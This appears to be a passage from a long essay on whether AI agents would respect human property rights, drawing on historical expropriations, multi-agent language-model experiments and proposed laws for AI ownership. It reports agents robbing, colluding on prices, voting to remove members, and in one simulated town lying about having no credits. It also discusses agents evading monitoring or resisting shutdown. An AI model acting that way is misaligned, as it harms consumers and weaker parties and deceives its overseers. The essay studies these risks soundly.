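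Merchant sailors were outside the pirates' order. Scientific American recounts Leeson's argument that the skull and crossbones helped pirates take ships with fewer losses, because merchant crews who saw it knew who was about to board them. Sailors who gave up early usually fared better than those who fought, so even outsiders had something like terms of surrender. A group can keep excellent order among its members and still be defeated if it robs someone stronger, as the pirates were. Within about ten years of 1716, navies and colonial courts had broken up most of the crews.

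The Maghribi traders are the standard example of community enforcement that lasted longer and did less harm. They were Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and we know about them from letters kept in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to Sicily and rely on an agent there to sell them honestly. The economist Avner Greif argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired only each other, shared news of cheating, and refused to employ an agent who had cheated any member until he paid compensation.

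Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, who also disputed the usual account of the Champagne fairs, reread the Maghribi traders' letters for *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They found few convincing cases of traders punishing someone who had cheated a third person. They also found traders going to Jewish and Muslim courts and doing business with people outside the supposed coalition. In their view, the Maghribis used the same mix of law and personal reputation as other medieval merchants.

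Greif replied that lawsuits between merchants and their agents were rare. Finding few recorded boycotts also fits his theory, since an effective threat of boycott seldom has to be carried out. But this makes the theory hard to test, because there would also be few boycotts to record if nobody had ever made the threat. Rare lawsuits are similarly hard to interpret, since merchants may have settled honestly because they could sue. It seems safest to say that reputation mattered and that courts were also available, so the Maghribi case can't show that reputation alone would have been enough.

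If Greif is right, outsiders to the coalition lost business, since members passed up profitable dealings with Jewish merchants from Italy. Exclusion didn't threaten those merchants' property, because they lived under their own rulers and courts. The foreign miners in California had no such protection.

### Secure property for some

Property rights inside a group can coexist for a long time with violent dispossession outside it. Slavery in what became the United States lasted more than two centuries. By 1860 nearly four million people were slaves in a country where free white people had courts, recorded titles and a constitution that protected what they owned. Lenders accepted slaves as security for loans, so the property system depended on excluding them.

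Something like Assadi's fear of being next did appear, but only after generations. In the 1850s, many white Northerners came to believe that a "Slave Power" in government threatened their own land and liberties, and this helped turn them against the spread of slavery. Even then, the order ended only with a civil war.

Adopting a stronger party's legal system did not keep the Cherokee safe. Assadi notes that they had taken up modern farming under a policy of Thomas Jefferson's. They also adopted a written constitution, signed treaties with the United States and used its courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia was already giving that land to white citizens by lottery, with titles its courts would enforce, and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it. In 1838 soldiers began marching about 16,000 Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 people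 died.

Assadi could correctly reply that the Cherokee were a separate nation and never fully shared a property system with Georgians, but humans and AI agents might not fully share one either. The Cherokee also had the law on their side, but it did not protect them because the people who controlled the army and the land office chose not to apply it.

Aboriginal Tasmanians had neither a court nor a treaty to protect them. Several thousand lived on the island when the British arrived in 1803. Settlers wanted the grassland for sheep, and after years of killing on both sides the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island. Only 47 were still alive in 1847, when the government moved them again. Thousands of Tasmanians today trace their descent to Aboriginal women, many of whom had lived with seal hunters.

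Assadi calls the British seizure of Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. He attributes this partly to the enormous gap in technology and partly to the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The second explanation is doubtful. George Augustus Robinson, whom the government sent to the remaining bands, persuaded most of them to give themselves up, apparently with promises that the government then broke. The Tasmanians could make an agreement but could not make the British keep it. The settlers also had little need for Tasmanian labour, because the island was a penal colony and convicts worked their farms.

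### How rare total expropriation was

Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely took everything. He told AXRP that some of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that princely houses such as Hyderabad's kept their lands throughout British rule. According to a story he repeats, the Mongols meant to kill the people of north China and turn the country into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

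Assadi is right that conquerors seldom took everything. But in his own examples, they held back because the people they had conquered were useful to them. The Mongols wanted taxes, and Assadi says the Spanish ennobled Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. Neither group seems to have worried that robbing the conquered would make other Mongols or Spaniards fear for their own property.

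| Case | What the stronger side mainly wanted | What the weaker side kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mongols in north China | Taxes on farming and crafts | Much of its land, subject to tax |
| Spanish in Mexico | Labour, tribute and silver | Some noble estates and town lands |
| British in India | Revenue and cooperative local rulers | Much of its land; some princes kept their states |
| Americans and the Cherokee | Land | Land in the West in exchange for its homeland |
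| Americans in California | Gold and land | Very little |
| British in Tasmania | Pasture | Almost nothing |

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and this table leaves out a lot, including the epidemics that killed most of Mexico's people. In these cases, though, the weaker side kept the most where the stronger side lived off the weaker side's work, and the least where settlers wanted the land and could find labour elsewhere. Humans who own land and machines but no longer work would be closer to the position of the Cherokee than to that of Chinese farmers, because AI agents might want their property without needing their labour.

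Assadi's claim that expropriation often hurts the takers has some support. He thinks Jackson's removal policy made other tribes less willing to negotiate and the later Indian wars worse. Removal led directly to a war with the Seminoles in Florida that lasted about seven years and killed around 1,500 American servicemen. But it also opened about 25 million acres to settlers, and most of the people who got the land didn't fight in the war or pay much of its cost. Expropriation can therefore harm the group as a whole and still happen because it benefits those who carry it out.

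Jefferson's gentler plan would have pressed tribes to give up most of their land in exchange for ploughs and training. Assadi considers this plan economically rational though not just, and told AXRP that the tribes might have needed only about 10% of their land. If AIs treated humans this way, we could be forced to sell nine tenths of our land and still survive, perhaps living better than before.

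### How weaker groups won better terms

In late precolonial west central Africa, some producers fared better than their weakness would suggest. Armed caravans came inland from the coast for ivory, rubber and wax, and could have robbed the villages that supplied them. Villagers kept little in stock, so a raid brought in almost nothing, and asked the caravans to hand over goods first and come back later for payment. Leeson describes this arrangement in *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the study on which Thompson based his model of payment in advance.

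Once a caravan had done this, it had a reason to keep the villagers alive and well, and even to protect them from other raiders, because they could not repay their debt if they were dead. The villagers turned a likely robber into something like a guardian, without a court and without becoming stronger. But their safety depended on offering work and local knowledge that the caravans lacked.

Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) that most societies in history kept the peace by giving powerful people privileges, such as monopolies, land and the right to form organisations. Members of the elite would lose the income from these privileges if fighting broke out, so each had a reason to avoid violence. Everyone else had to be excluded, because privileges open to all would have been worth little.

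In a few countries, elites later turned these privileges into general rights. North and colleagues think that three conditions made this possible: a rule of law that bound elites in their dealings with each other, organisations that outlived their founders, and political control over the military. A privilege that depended on a ruler's favour was insecure, so its holders could gain by making it a right that all elites held on the same terms. Once courts applied such rights regardless of who held them, extending them to more people became easier, and sometimes profitable. In the early nineteenth century, for example, founding an American company usually required a special act of a state legislature. By the middle of the century, many states let anyone found one by filing the right forms.

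This is the most hopeful precedent for humans under an order that agents run, because it suggests that agents might widen protection for their own security even if they don't care about us. But North and colleagues count only about 25 countries, with 15% of the world's people, that have completed the change, and exclusive orders lasted for thousands of years before it. The people whom these countries let in were also potential workers, taxpayers, soldiers and investors, so an elite that gave them rights usually got something back.

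### How far the comparison holds

Even the people who lost most in these cases could work, fight, flee or find allies, and sometimes this was enough to change the rules. Around 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them former slaves, fought for the Union in the Civil War. Several hundred Cherokee stayed behind in the mountains of North Carolina, where their descendants still live. In 1853 a Californian storekeeper named Standard shot a man dead while defending Chinese miners from a mob that had broken into his store. Humans might lack such means of resistance against much stronger agents.

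The comparison may also be too pessimistic. Assadi points out that Jackson's voters acted partly out of racism, whereas the usual worry about AI is about agents that would take our property only if they gained from it. Agents without that hostility might pass up thefts that human settlers would have committed even at a loss. Humans also start out owning nearly everything and writing the law, which was never true of the Tasmanians or the slaves.

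California's Mexican landowners had also begun as owners. The treaty that ended the Mexican-American War in 1848 promised to respect their property, and they became US citizens. In 1851 Congress made them prove their titles before a commission. The commission and the courts eventually upheld about three quarters of the claims, but a case took 17 years on average. By then many families had sold or lost their land to pay lawyers, lenders and taxes, or had lost it to squatters they couldn't remove.

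## Experiments with simulated societies and markets of AI agents

The historical cases involved only people, and AI agents may behave differently. Researchers have therefore put language models into small simulated worlds, given them something to compete for, and recorded whether they robbed, traded, punished or made rules. Researchers can also rerun a simulation with one condition changed, which they can't do with the gold rush.

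The results are hard to interpret because researchers design the simulated world and write the agents' instructions. If the instructions tell a model to be selfish and describe robbery as profitable, any robberies mostly show that the model follows instructions. Language models are also trained on Hobbes, economics textbooks and accounts of similar experiments on people, so they may be reproducing behavior described in those texts.

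### Submission to a single ruler

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would fight until they gave power to a sovereign. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same development among nine agents run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or make a gift. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate and could no longer refuse the robber's demands, but it could expect protection against everyone else.

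In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under one ruler. Across 85 runs with varied settings, robberies made up 39% of all actions before a single ruler emerged and 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade offers from 13% to 23%, but no agent ever made a gift.

Much of this came from the set-up. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred, that they had no ethical restraints, and that they should rob whenever they had less than one unit of food. They also told them that an agent should concede once it had lost many times to the same robber. Under the stated rules, submission was permanent and an agent that submitted took all its own subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but not rise. When the researchers limited the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted.

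Hunger probably wasn't the reason for the robberies. A day's farming yielded an average of half a unit of food per unit of land, so an agent with its original 10 units of land could expect 5 units of food, enough for five days. But the instructions said that winning fights raised an agent's social position and farming did not.

Robbers waited longer before their next robbery if the victim had fought back than if it had given in, and this result depends less on the instructions than the others do. The theory of repeated games would predict it, and it is a bad sign for a party that can't fight back, like the laboratory in the data centre. The subordinates also had little protection, because their ruler could still take whatever it liked.

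### Sharing a lake

A fishing quota is a simple property rule because it limits how much each party may take from a common stock. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents share a lake for up to 12 months. Each month, they decide how many fish to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's capacity of 100, so the group can catch 50 a month indefinitely. Agents can punish one that takes too much only by overfishing in return.

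Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the simulated lake of fish. Only the strongest models ever kept fish in the lake for the full year, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting agents talk to each other helped, and so did asking them to consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did. In a 2026 extension, agents voted on policy proposals and elected a leader. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking among AI agents, reports that groups with a leader lasted longer and did better than groups without one.

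The leader could not enforce anything, since each agent still chose its own catch. The extension therefore supports Hadfield and Weingast's idea that a public announcement can coordinate a group, but it doesn't test their claim that members would join in punishing whoever ignores it.

### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to be subject to enforcement. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one without these powers. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

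If all seven agents are in the same group, each token that an agent contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that agent. An agent that contributes nothing ends up about 15 tokens better off than if it had contributed all 20. Agents can spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent, so if all six others punished a free-rider once, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by not contributing. But punishers don't get their tokens back, so each agent is better off if the others do the punishing. The experimenters also shuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

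| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices to join the punishing group | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
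| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each contributed less than every ordinary model. In the human experiment that the design copies, contributions averaged 18.3, and 93% of participants had chosen the punishing group by the final rounds.

The most cooperative models rewarded others far more often than they punished them. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, and GPT-4o gave practically none, whereas people in the earlier experiment gave 166. These models had no free riders among them and so had little to punish, which means their cooperation doesn't show that they would pay to stop a thief. Punishment could also do more harm than good. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had neither contributed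 nor punished.

The prompts described the rules and the history of play without suggesting a goal, which makes the results more informative than those of *Artificial Leviathan*. Training may still explain part of these results. Public-goods games are common in economics, and a model trained to be helpful might contribute simply because contributing looks like the decent answer.

### Agents that write their own laws

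The researchers chose the institutions in all these experiments, but Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write their own. Five agents share a lake like the one in GovSim for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. After fishing, they can propose laws written as short computer programs. The simulation tests each program and shows the agents a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority vote runs automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or permanently remove an agent from the group.

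Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, five times each in every condition. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 21 of 40 runs without laws and in 30 of 40 runs with them. This is only weak evidence that self-government helped. After correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made, a difference this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. The group then has to share savings, remove somebody or let somebody starve. Agents with the power to make laws avoided starvation in 1 run of 40, and agents without it never did. Across all three versions of the lake, 17% of proposed laws would visibly have removed a particular agent. Of these, 1.6% passed, compared with 35% of proposed laws that capped catches.

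Self-interest explains part of this. In the harshest version, agents almost never voted for a law that would remove them (6%). But agents that would have stayed, and that the law would probably have saved, rarely voted for it either (18%). They might have feared being removed next, as Assadi's argument would suggest, or training might have made the models averse to harming others.

Rehm then took one removal law from an earlier run and asked the models to vote on it repeatedly with small changes. When the preview named the agent that the law would remove at once, 8% of votes were in favour. When the law would remove an agent only in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim, 55% were in favour. Two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most had noticed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for the law every time it mentioned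 the removal, whereas GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned the removal in 95% of its explanations and never voted for the law.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt could have an even larger effect. Under severe scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time when the prompt contained nothing about duty or self-interest. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Any one of these figures is a poor basis for inferring how AI agents treat each other, because a different prompt might reverse the result.

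The votes on removing others are more relevant to property. When Rehm told voters that the removed agent would not survive, support fell by 10 percentage points. When they learned that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided, support fell by 28 points, with declines in all eight models. These agents gave more weight to a procedural rule than to the victim's death. If that holds elsewhere, existing human titles might restrain agents for as long as agents regard them as part of the rules. The corresponding danger is a law like the delayed one. Agents might pass a law that would transfer the savings of any account with no recent earnings in some future shortage, because it names nobody and they would not have to vote directly on taking a human's savings.

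When the group began with 100 units in a common treasury, the agents proposed almost no removals and shared out the money. The treasury could cover the shortage of 7 fish a round for more than 12 rounds if the group fished within its limits. Even so, all five agents survived in only 10 of 40 runs. In the other runs, the agents overfished or failed to pass the necessary laws in time.

Prompts can also suggest which laws to write. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an experiment on constitutions for groups of agents, each agent's prompt includes questions about whether the record of eliminations shows a pattern and whether the constitution has gaps that lead to poor outcomes. An agent that then proposes a rule against elimination may just be following the prompt's suggestion.

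### A town with ten residents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 locations, and agents could take over 120 actions, including stealing, punching and burning down buildings. They died if they didn't maintain their energy. At the town hall they could pass laws with 70% of the vote, and the results could be irreversible. The experiment used five towns. Four each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

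| Model in the town | Alive after 15 days | Theft, violence and arson | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 32 new articles in the constitution |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rising throughout | 12 new articles |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 acts, mostly early | 15 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rapid increase until the end | A few proposals |
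| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |

The agents' instructions prohibited theft, violence and deception in three separate places, so the experiment mainly tests whether models keep rules that humans give them. Akkil and colleagues, who work for the company that built the platform, ran each town several times. They say that the overall pattern was consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each town. They also chose cheap versions of the models, so the table is a poor guide to what each developer's best model would do.

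Even so, secure property was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival in these towns, though the theory tends to link the two. The Gemini agents all survived while robbing and burning, and the GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes and all died. The theory's link may not have appeared because 15 days is too short for theft to discourage anybody from investing.

The most orderly town, whose agents ran on Claude, also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, agents there asked others for help, saying that they had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's accounts showed that they still had credits. Agents in the Grok town often offered to buy votes, but across all five towns Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote purchases and no completed bribes. Some of the promised payments never arrived, as one would expect among agents with no way to enforce a deal.

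The Claude town's new articles included a tax on inaction. Like the Californian miners, the agents had made a rule against members who did nothing. One article in one town proves little, but a rule like this would work against idle owners.

In the mixed town, agents running on Grok broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% when they lived only with each other. The Claude agents committed three offences in the mixed town, while those living only with each other committed none. Akkil and colleagues conclude that how safely an agent behaves depends partly on its neighbours. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on three Grok agents and two Claude agents. Crime in the mixed town also rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues tentatively attribute to restraint or saturation. But seven of the ten agents died, so there may simply have been fewer left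 to commit crimes.

### Whether stronger models keep better order

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cooperate better. In GovSim, only the strongest models of 2024 could keep the lake's fish from running out. In the public-goods game, reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones, and Rehm lists several other studies in which stronger models cooperated less. But in the harshest version of Rehm's experiment, letting the models reason at length raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%.

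Differences between the games may explain much of this. Emptying a lake hurts the agent that does it, so an agent that thinks ahead has a selfish reason to hold back. In the public-goods game, an agent loses about 0.77 of every token it contributes, and because names are shuffled each round, contributing can't earn it a better reputation. A model that reasons well about its own payoff will therefore protect the lake and keep its tokens. On this reading, stronger models keep self-enforcing rules and notice sooner when a rule isn't self-enforcing, so they are not more or less orderly overall.

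The o3-mini results don't quite fit this interpretation, because the model contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer. The interpretation also doesn't show how future models will behave, since all these experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of autumn 2026.

Rehm's reasoning agents had reduced the number of members in all 11 of their successful runs. Better reasoning produced a more stable order, but one that protected fewer agents.

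### Learning to punish a price cut

Price collusion gives the clearest laboratory evidence that AI systems can create and enforce a rule among themselves. Each seller can profit by undercutting the rest, much as each agent in the data centre can gain by stealing, so prices stay high only if the other sellers punish any seller that lowers its price. Customers have no part in the arrangement but pay the higher prices.

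Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every round. Two such programs set prices in a simulated market. Each could see the previous round's prices, but they couldn't communicate and had no instructions about cooperation. With a production cost of 1, competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The programs settled on prices in between, and their profits were typically 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

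To find out what held the prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back to where they had been. In most cases, the program that cut first lost more than it gained. This is close to the forgiving punishment that Milgrom and colleagues analysed for medieval traders. The programs can't have learned it from training text, because they had none.

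The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, more than any real market would allow. Collusion also weakened with more sellers. Profits were about 85% of the way to the monopoly level with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. According to the literature review in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), other learning methods can lead to competitive outcomes, and some apparent collusion may only reflect programs that stopped exploring too early.

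Language models need far less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents running on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were much lower, though still above that level, when slightly different instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more. The agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war. GPT-4's training data presumably covered price wars, so the model may have started with the convention that Calvano's programs had to discover.

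Sellers can also collude by dividing customers between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which companies run by language models chose how much of several products to make. Without exchanging messages, the companies came to specialise, each leaving some products largely to the other. This division is very close to a property rule, because each company treats part of the market as its own and stays out of the other's part.

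In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In one version, several agents compete in the same place. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its three competitors and proposed common prices, such as $2.50 for standard items. They agreed and raised their prices. Each agent had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which comes close to an invitation to fix prices. The episode is clearer evidence of agents making an agreement than of agents enforcing one, because enforcement is only tested when a member tries to cheat.

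Using an AI system as a representative might not protect consumers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Affonso in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned complementary strategies, without any agreement between them. Both exploited the biases of the AI agents shopping for consumers, and the consumers lost money. People who rely on AI representatives to defend their property could lose some of it in the same way.

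### Stopping collusion with published penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used Lin's market to test two remedies for collusion. They simulated pairs of companies using six combinations of language models, with 90 runs in each condition. In one condition, the instructions banned collusion. In another, the researchers published a list of rules, penalties and ways for an offender to regain good standing. Software outside the agents monitored the market for signs of collusion, applied the penalties and kept a permanent record, but didn't alter the companies' decisions.

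Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs with no remedy, but in only 5 of the 90 runs (5.6%) with automatic penalties. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Agents in the Claude town did obey a written ban on theft, so instructions can work for some models and some temptations. But where obeying the rule directly reduced the agents' profits, it took a penalty to make them comply.

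This is encouraging for anyone who controls the market. However, a third party enforced the penalties. The researchers owned the simulation, and the companies could not bribe the monitoring software, switch it off or move to a market without it. If agents could do these things, the result would depend on whether humans could still enforce the penalties.

The experiments also do not show that agents would set up such a system to protect outsiders. The companies in the simulation had good reason to prefer a market without penalties. Agents could make their own laws in Rehm's lake and in the towns, and the laws they made served members.

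### Idle owners in the laboratory

None of the experiments described here includes a weak group that owns something, produces nothing and can't retaliate. The agents in the lake and the public-goods game start equal. In *Artificial Leviathan*, the weaker agents can still farm and fight, and strength matters little, because an agent stronger than its opponent by the typical spread of 0.2 wins only 55% of fights. Customers in the market experiments are the closest to outsiders, but they have money that sellers can get only by selling them something.

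In related experiments, Normann and Sternberg (2023) put a simple pricing program into laboratory markets with human sellers. In markets with three sellers, prices were higher when one seller was the program than when all three were people. But the humans were competitors who could punish the program by cutting their own prices, so they were part of the arrangement rather than outsiders to it.

These experiments are also limited by their size. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that no existing system is yet fully a society of AI agents, which they think requires shared rules and a large population of agents with real autonomy, their own objectives, and lasting relationships. Ten agents can keep property rules without the shared records that millions would need. Large groups may also develop habits that none of their members had. Lee and colleagues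 cite an experiment in which language models settled on shared conventions and showed a strong collective bias, even though the individual agents were unbiased.

An experimenter could adapt Rehm's lake to test the dispute between Assadi and his critics by adding two members who hold large savings but can't fish, vote or punish anyone. The five fishing agents could pass a law that takes those savings, and the experimenter would compare how often they do so in three versions. In the first, the fishing agents never lose the ability to fish. In the second, each may lose it later and have to live on its own savings, as Assadi expects to happen to AI agents. In the third, they face the same risk, but the two added members carry a label that no fishing agent can ever acquire, which represents being human. If Assadi is right, the agents should take the savings much less often in the second version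 than in the first. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the label to remove most of that protection.

This experiment would measure whether agents extend a rule to owners who can do nothing for them, which the existing experiments leave open. The result would have to hold up under several prompts, because one sentence in the prompt changed the votes on removal so much. Even then, a result from five agents sharing a simulated lake wouldn't settle what much stronger agents would do with real property.

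## What deployed agents have done, and who enforces their rules now

AI agents can already spend real money, and in 2025 several companies published technical standards for these payments. With x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, an agent asks a website for a data file, for example, and the website replies with a price. The agent sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar), and receives the file. No person has to open an account or approve the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps the user more involved through mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and on what terms. If a user allows $200 for concert tickets and the agent spends $2,000, the mandate is evidence that the agent exceeded its authority.

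Who settles a dispute depends on how the agent paid. If it paid by card, the cardholder can ask the bank to reverse the charge. If it paid in a stablecoin, nobody can reverse the payment once the blockchain has recorded it, although the issuer can often freeze the tokens in the recipient's wallet. Humans run both the banks and the issuers, and a victim who wants more than these remedies has to sue a person or a company.

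Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key can spend its contents, so an agent with the only copy of the key would possess the money, no matter who legally owned it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. The bot's holdings were later worth more than a million dollars on paper because of a cryptocurrency it had promoted. But the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so he held the money on its behalf.

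### Who owns what an agent controls

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a legal status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but in 2020 it concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the country's first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*. The law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) adds North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Tennessee as the fourth state to pass one. The post found bills in twelve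 states since 2022, many with nearly identical wording, and almost no organised opposition.

Only a legal person can own anything, so a law that denies AI systems personhood also prevents them from owning property. As introduced, Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would explicitly bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property. According to the Ohio Legislature's analysis, the bill would attribute an AI's assets to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Fox News reports that a Missouri bill would also bar AI systems from owning property.

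One aim of these bills is to keep humans accountable for harm. If an agent stole the laboratory's machines in the data centre, Ohio's rule would give the laboratory someone to sue. That helps only if the laboratory can find the responsible person and that person can pay. The laws also have a drawback if Assadi is right, because they make the same distinction between AIs and humans that he hopes agents won't make.

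Existing company law may offer a way around the ban on ownership. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could found an American limited liability company, adopt rules that bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company would then own property that the program controlled. The idea remains largely theoretical. The Ohio bill seems designed to prevent such arrangements, since it would also void any attempt to make an AI a company's manager or director.

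### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company for AI agents. They begin with the problem of finding the culprit when an agent does harm. In their example, a user asks an AI to speed up a home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

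Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. They think human liability alone won't be enough, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews.

Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $500 on data. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Every A-corp would need an identifiable human owner, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

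Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from the agents' own interests. An AI needs computing power for whatever it wants to do, and the A-corp would own that computing power. A manager that gave broad powers to an AI with different goals might lose everything to it, so managers would have good reason to check their subordinates. A-corps that did this badly would tend to go bankrupt. The survivors are expected to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to obey the law because paying damages would leave them with fewer resources.

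The legal scholar Noam Kolt is more doubtful about penalties. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he points out that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them. Designing agents to value these things could be dangerous. An agent that cared about its own money might put it ahead of its owner's interests, and one that cared about its freedom might resist shutdown.

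Arbel and colleagues can answer part of this, because their agents would need money only as a means to other goals. That answer holds for an agent with a long project ahead of it, but an agent whose work ends tonight has little to lose from a fine tomorrow. Similarly, neither tenant in the data centre fears retaliation on the last day if both know it is the last.

The size of an A-corp also matters, because a court can't take more than the A-corp owns. Suppose an A-corp with assets of 10 could gain 30 by fraud, with an even chance of getting caught. If caught, it has to return the 30 and loses its own 10. On average it gains 15 and loses 5, so the fraud is profitable. To make the fraud unprofitable, the A-corp's assets would have to be more than 30, or more than 90 if the chance of getting caught were one in four. A law could require A-corps to hold enough capital or insurance, but that would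 keep out small ones.

If this worked, agents would have a practical interest in secure property, and humans would still hold the shares. The scheme is narrower than Salib and Goldstein's earlier proposal, which would let AIs hold property themselves. Like Millidge's shareholders, the human owners might have little control over the agents running the business. The scheme also depends on third-party enforcement by humans, and would fail if courts could no longer seize an A-corp's assets.

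### Building the institutions first

Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh ask in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) what institutions markets will need once AI agents trade in them. Human traders already rely on legal names, company registers and courts. An agent can copy itself or disappear, so somebody would have to build equivalents for agents.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people should design agent markets early and deliberately. They classify agent economies by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily money and shocks can pass between them and the human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. The markets they propose would auction scarce resources and give agents credentials to prove who they are. They also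 consider giving each user's agent the same starting budget, so that rich users' agents wouldn't always outbid the rest.

The theory of focal points supports setting rules early, because existing rules have a large advantage and humans can still choose them. Early rules may not last, though. Many of California's Mexican landowners lost their land despite having older titles. A less permeable agent economy would also depend on barriers that agents couldn't get around.

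### Petrol stations that stopped competing

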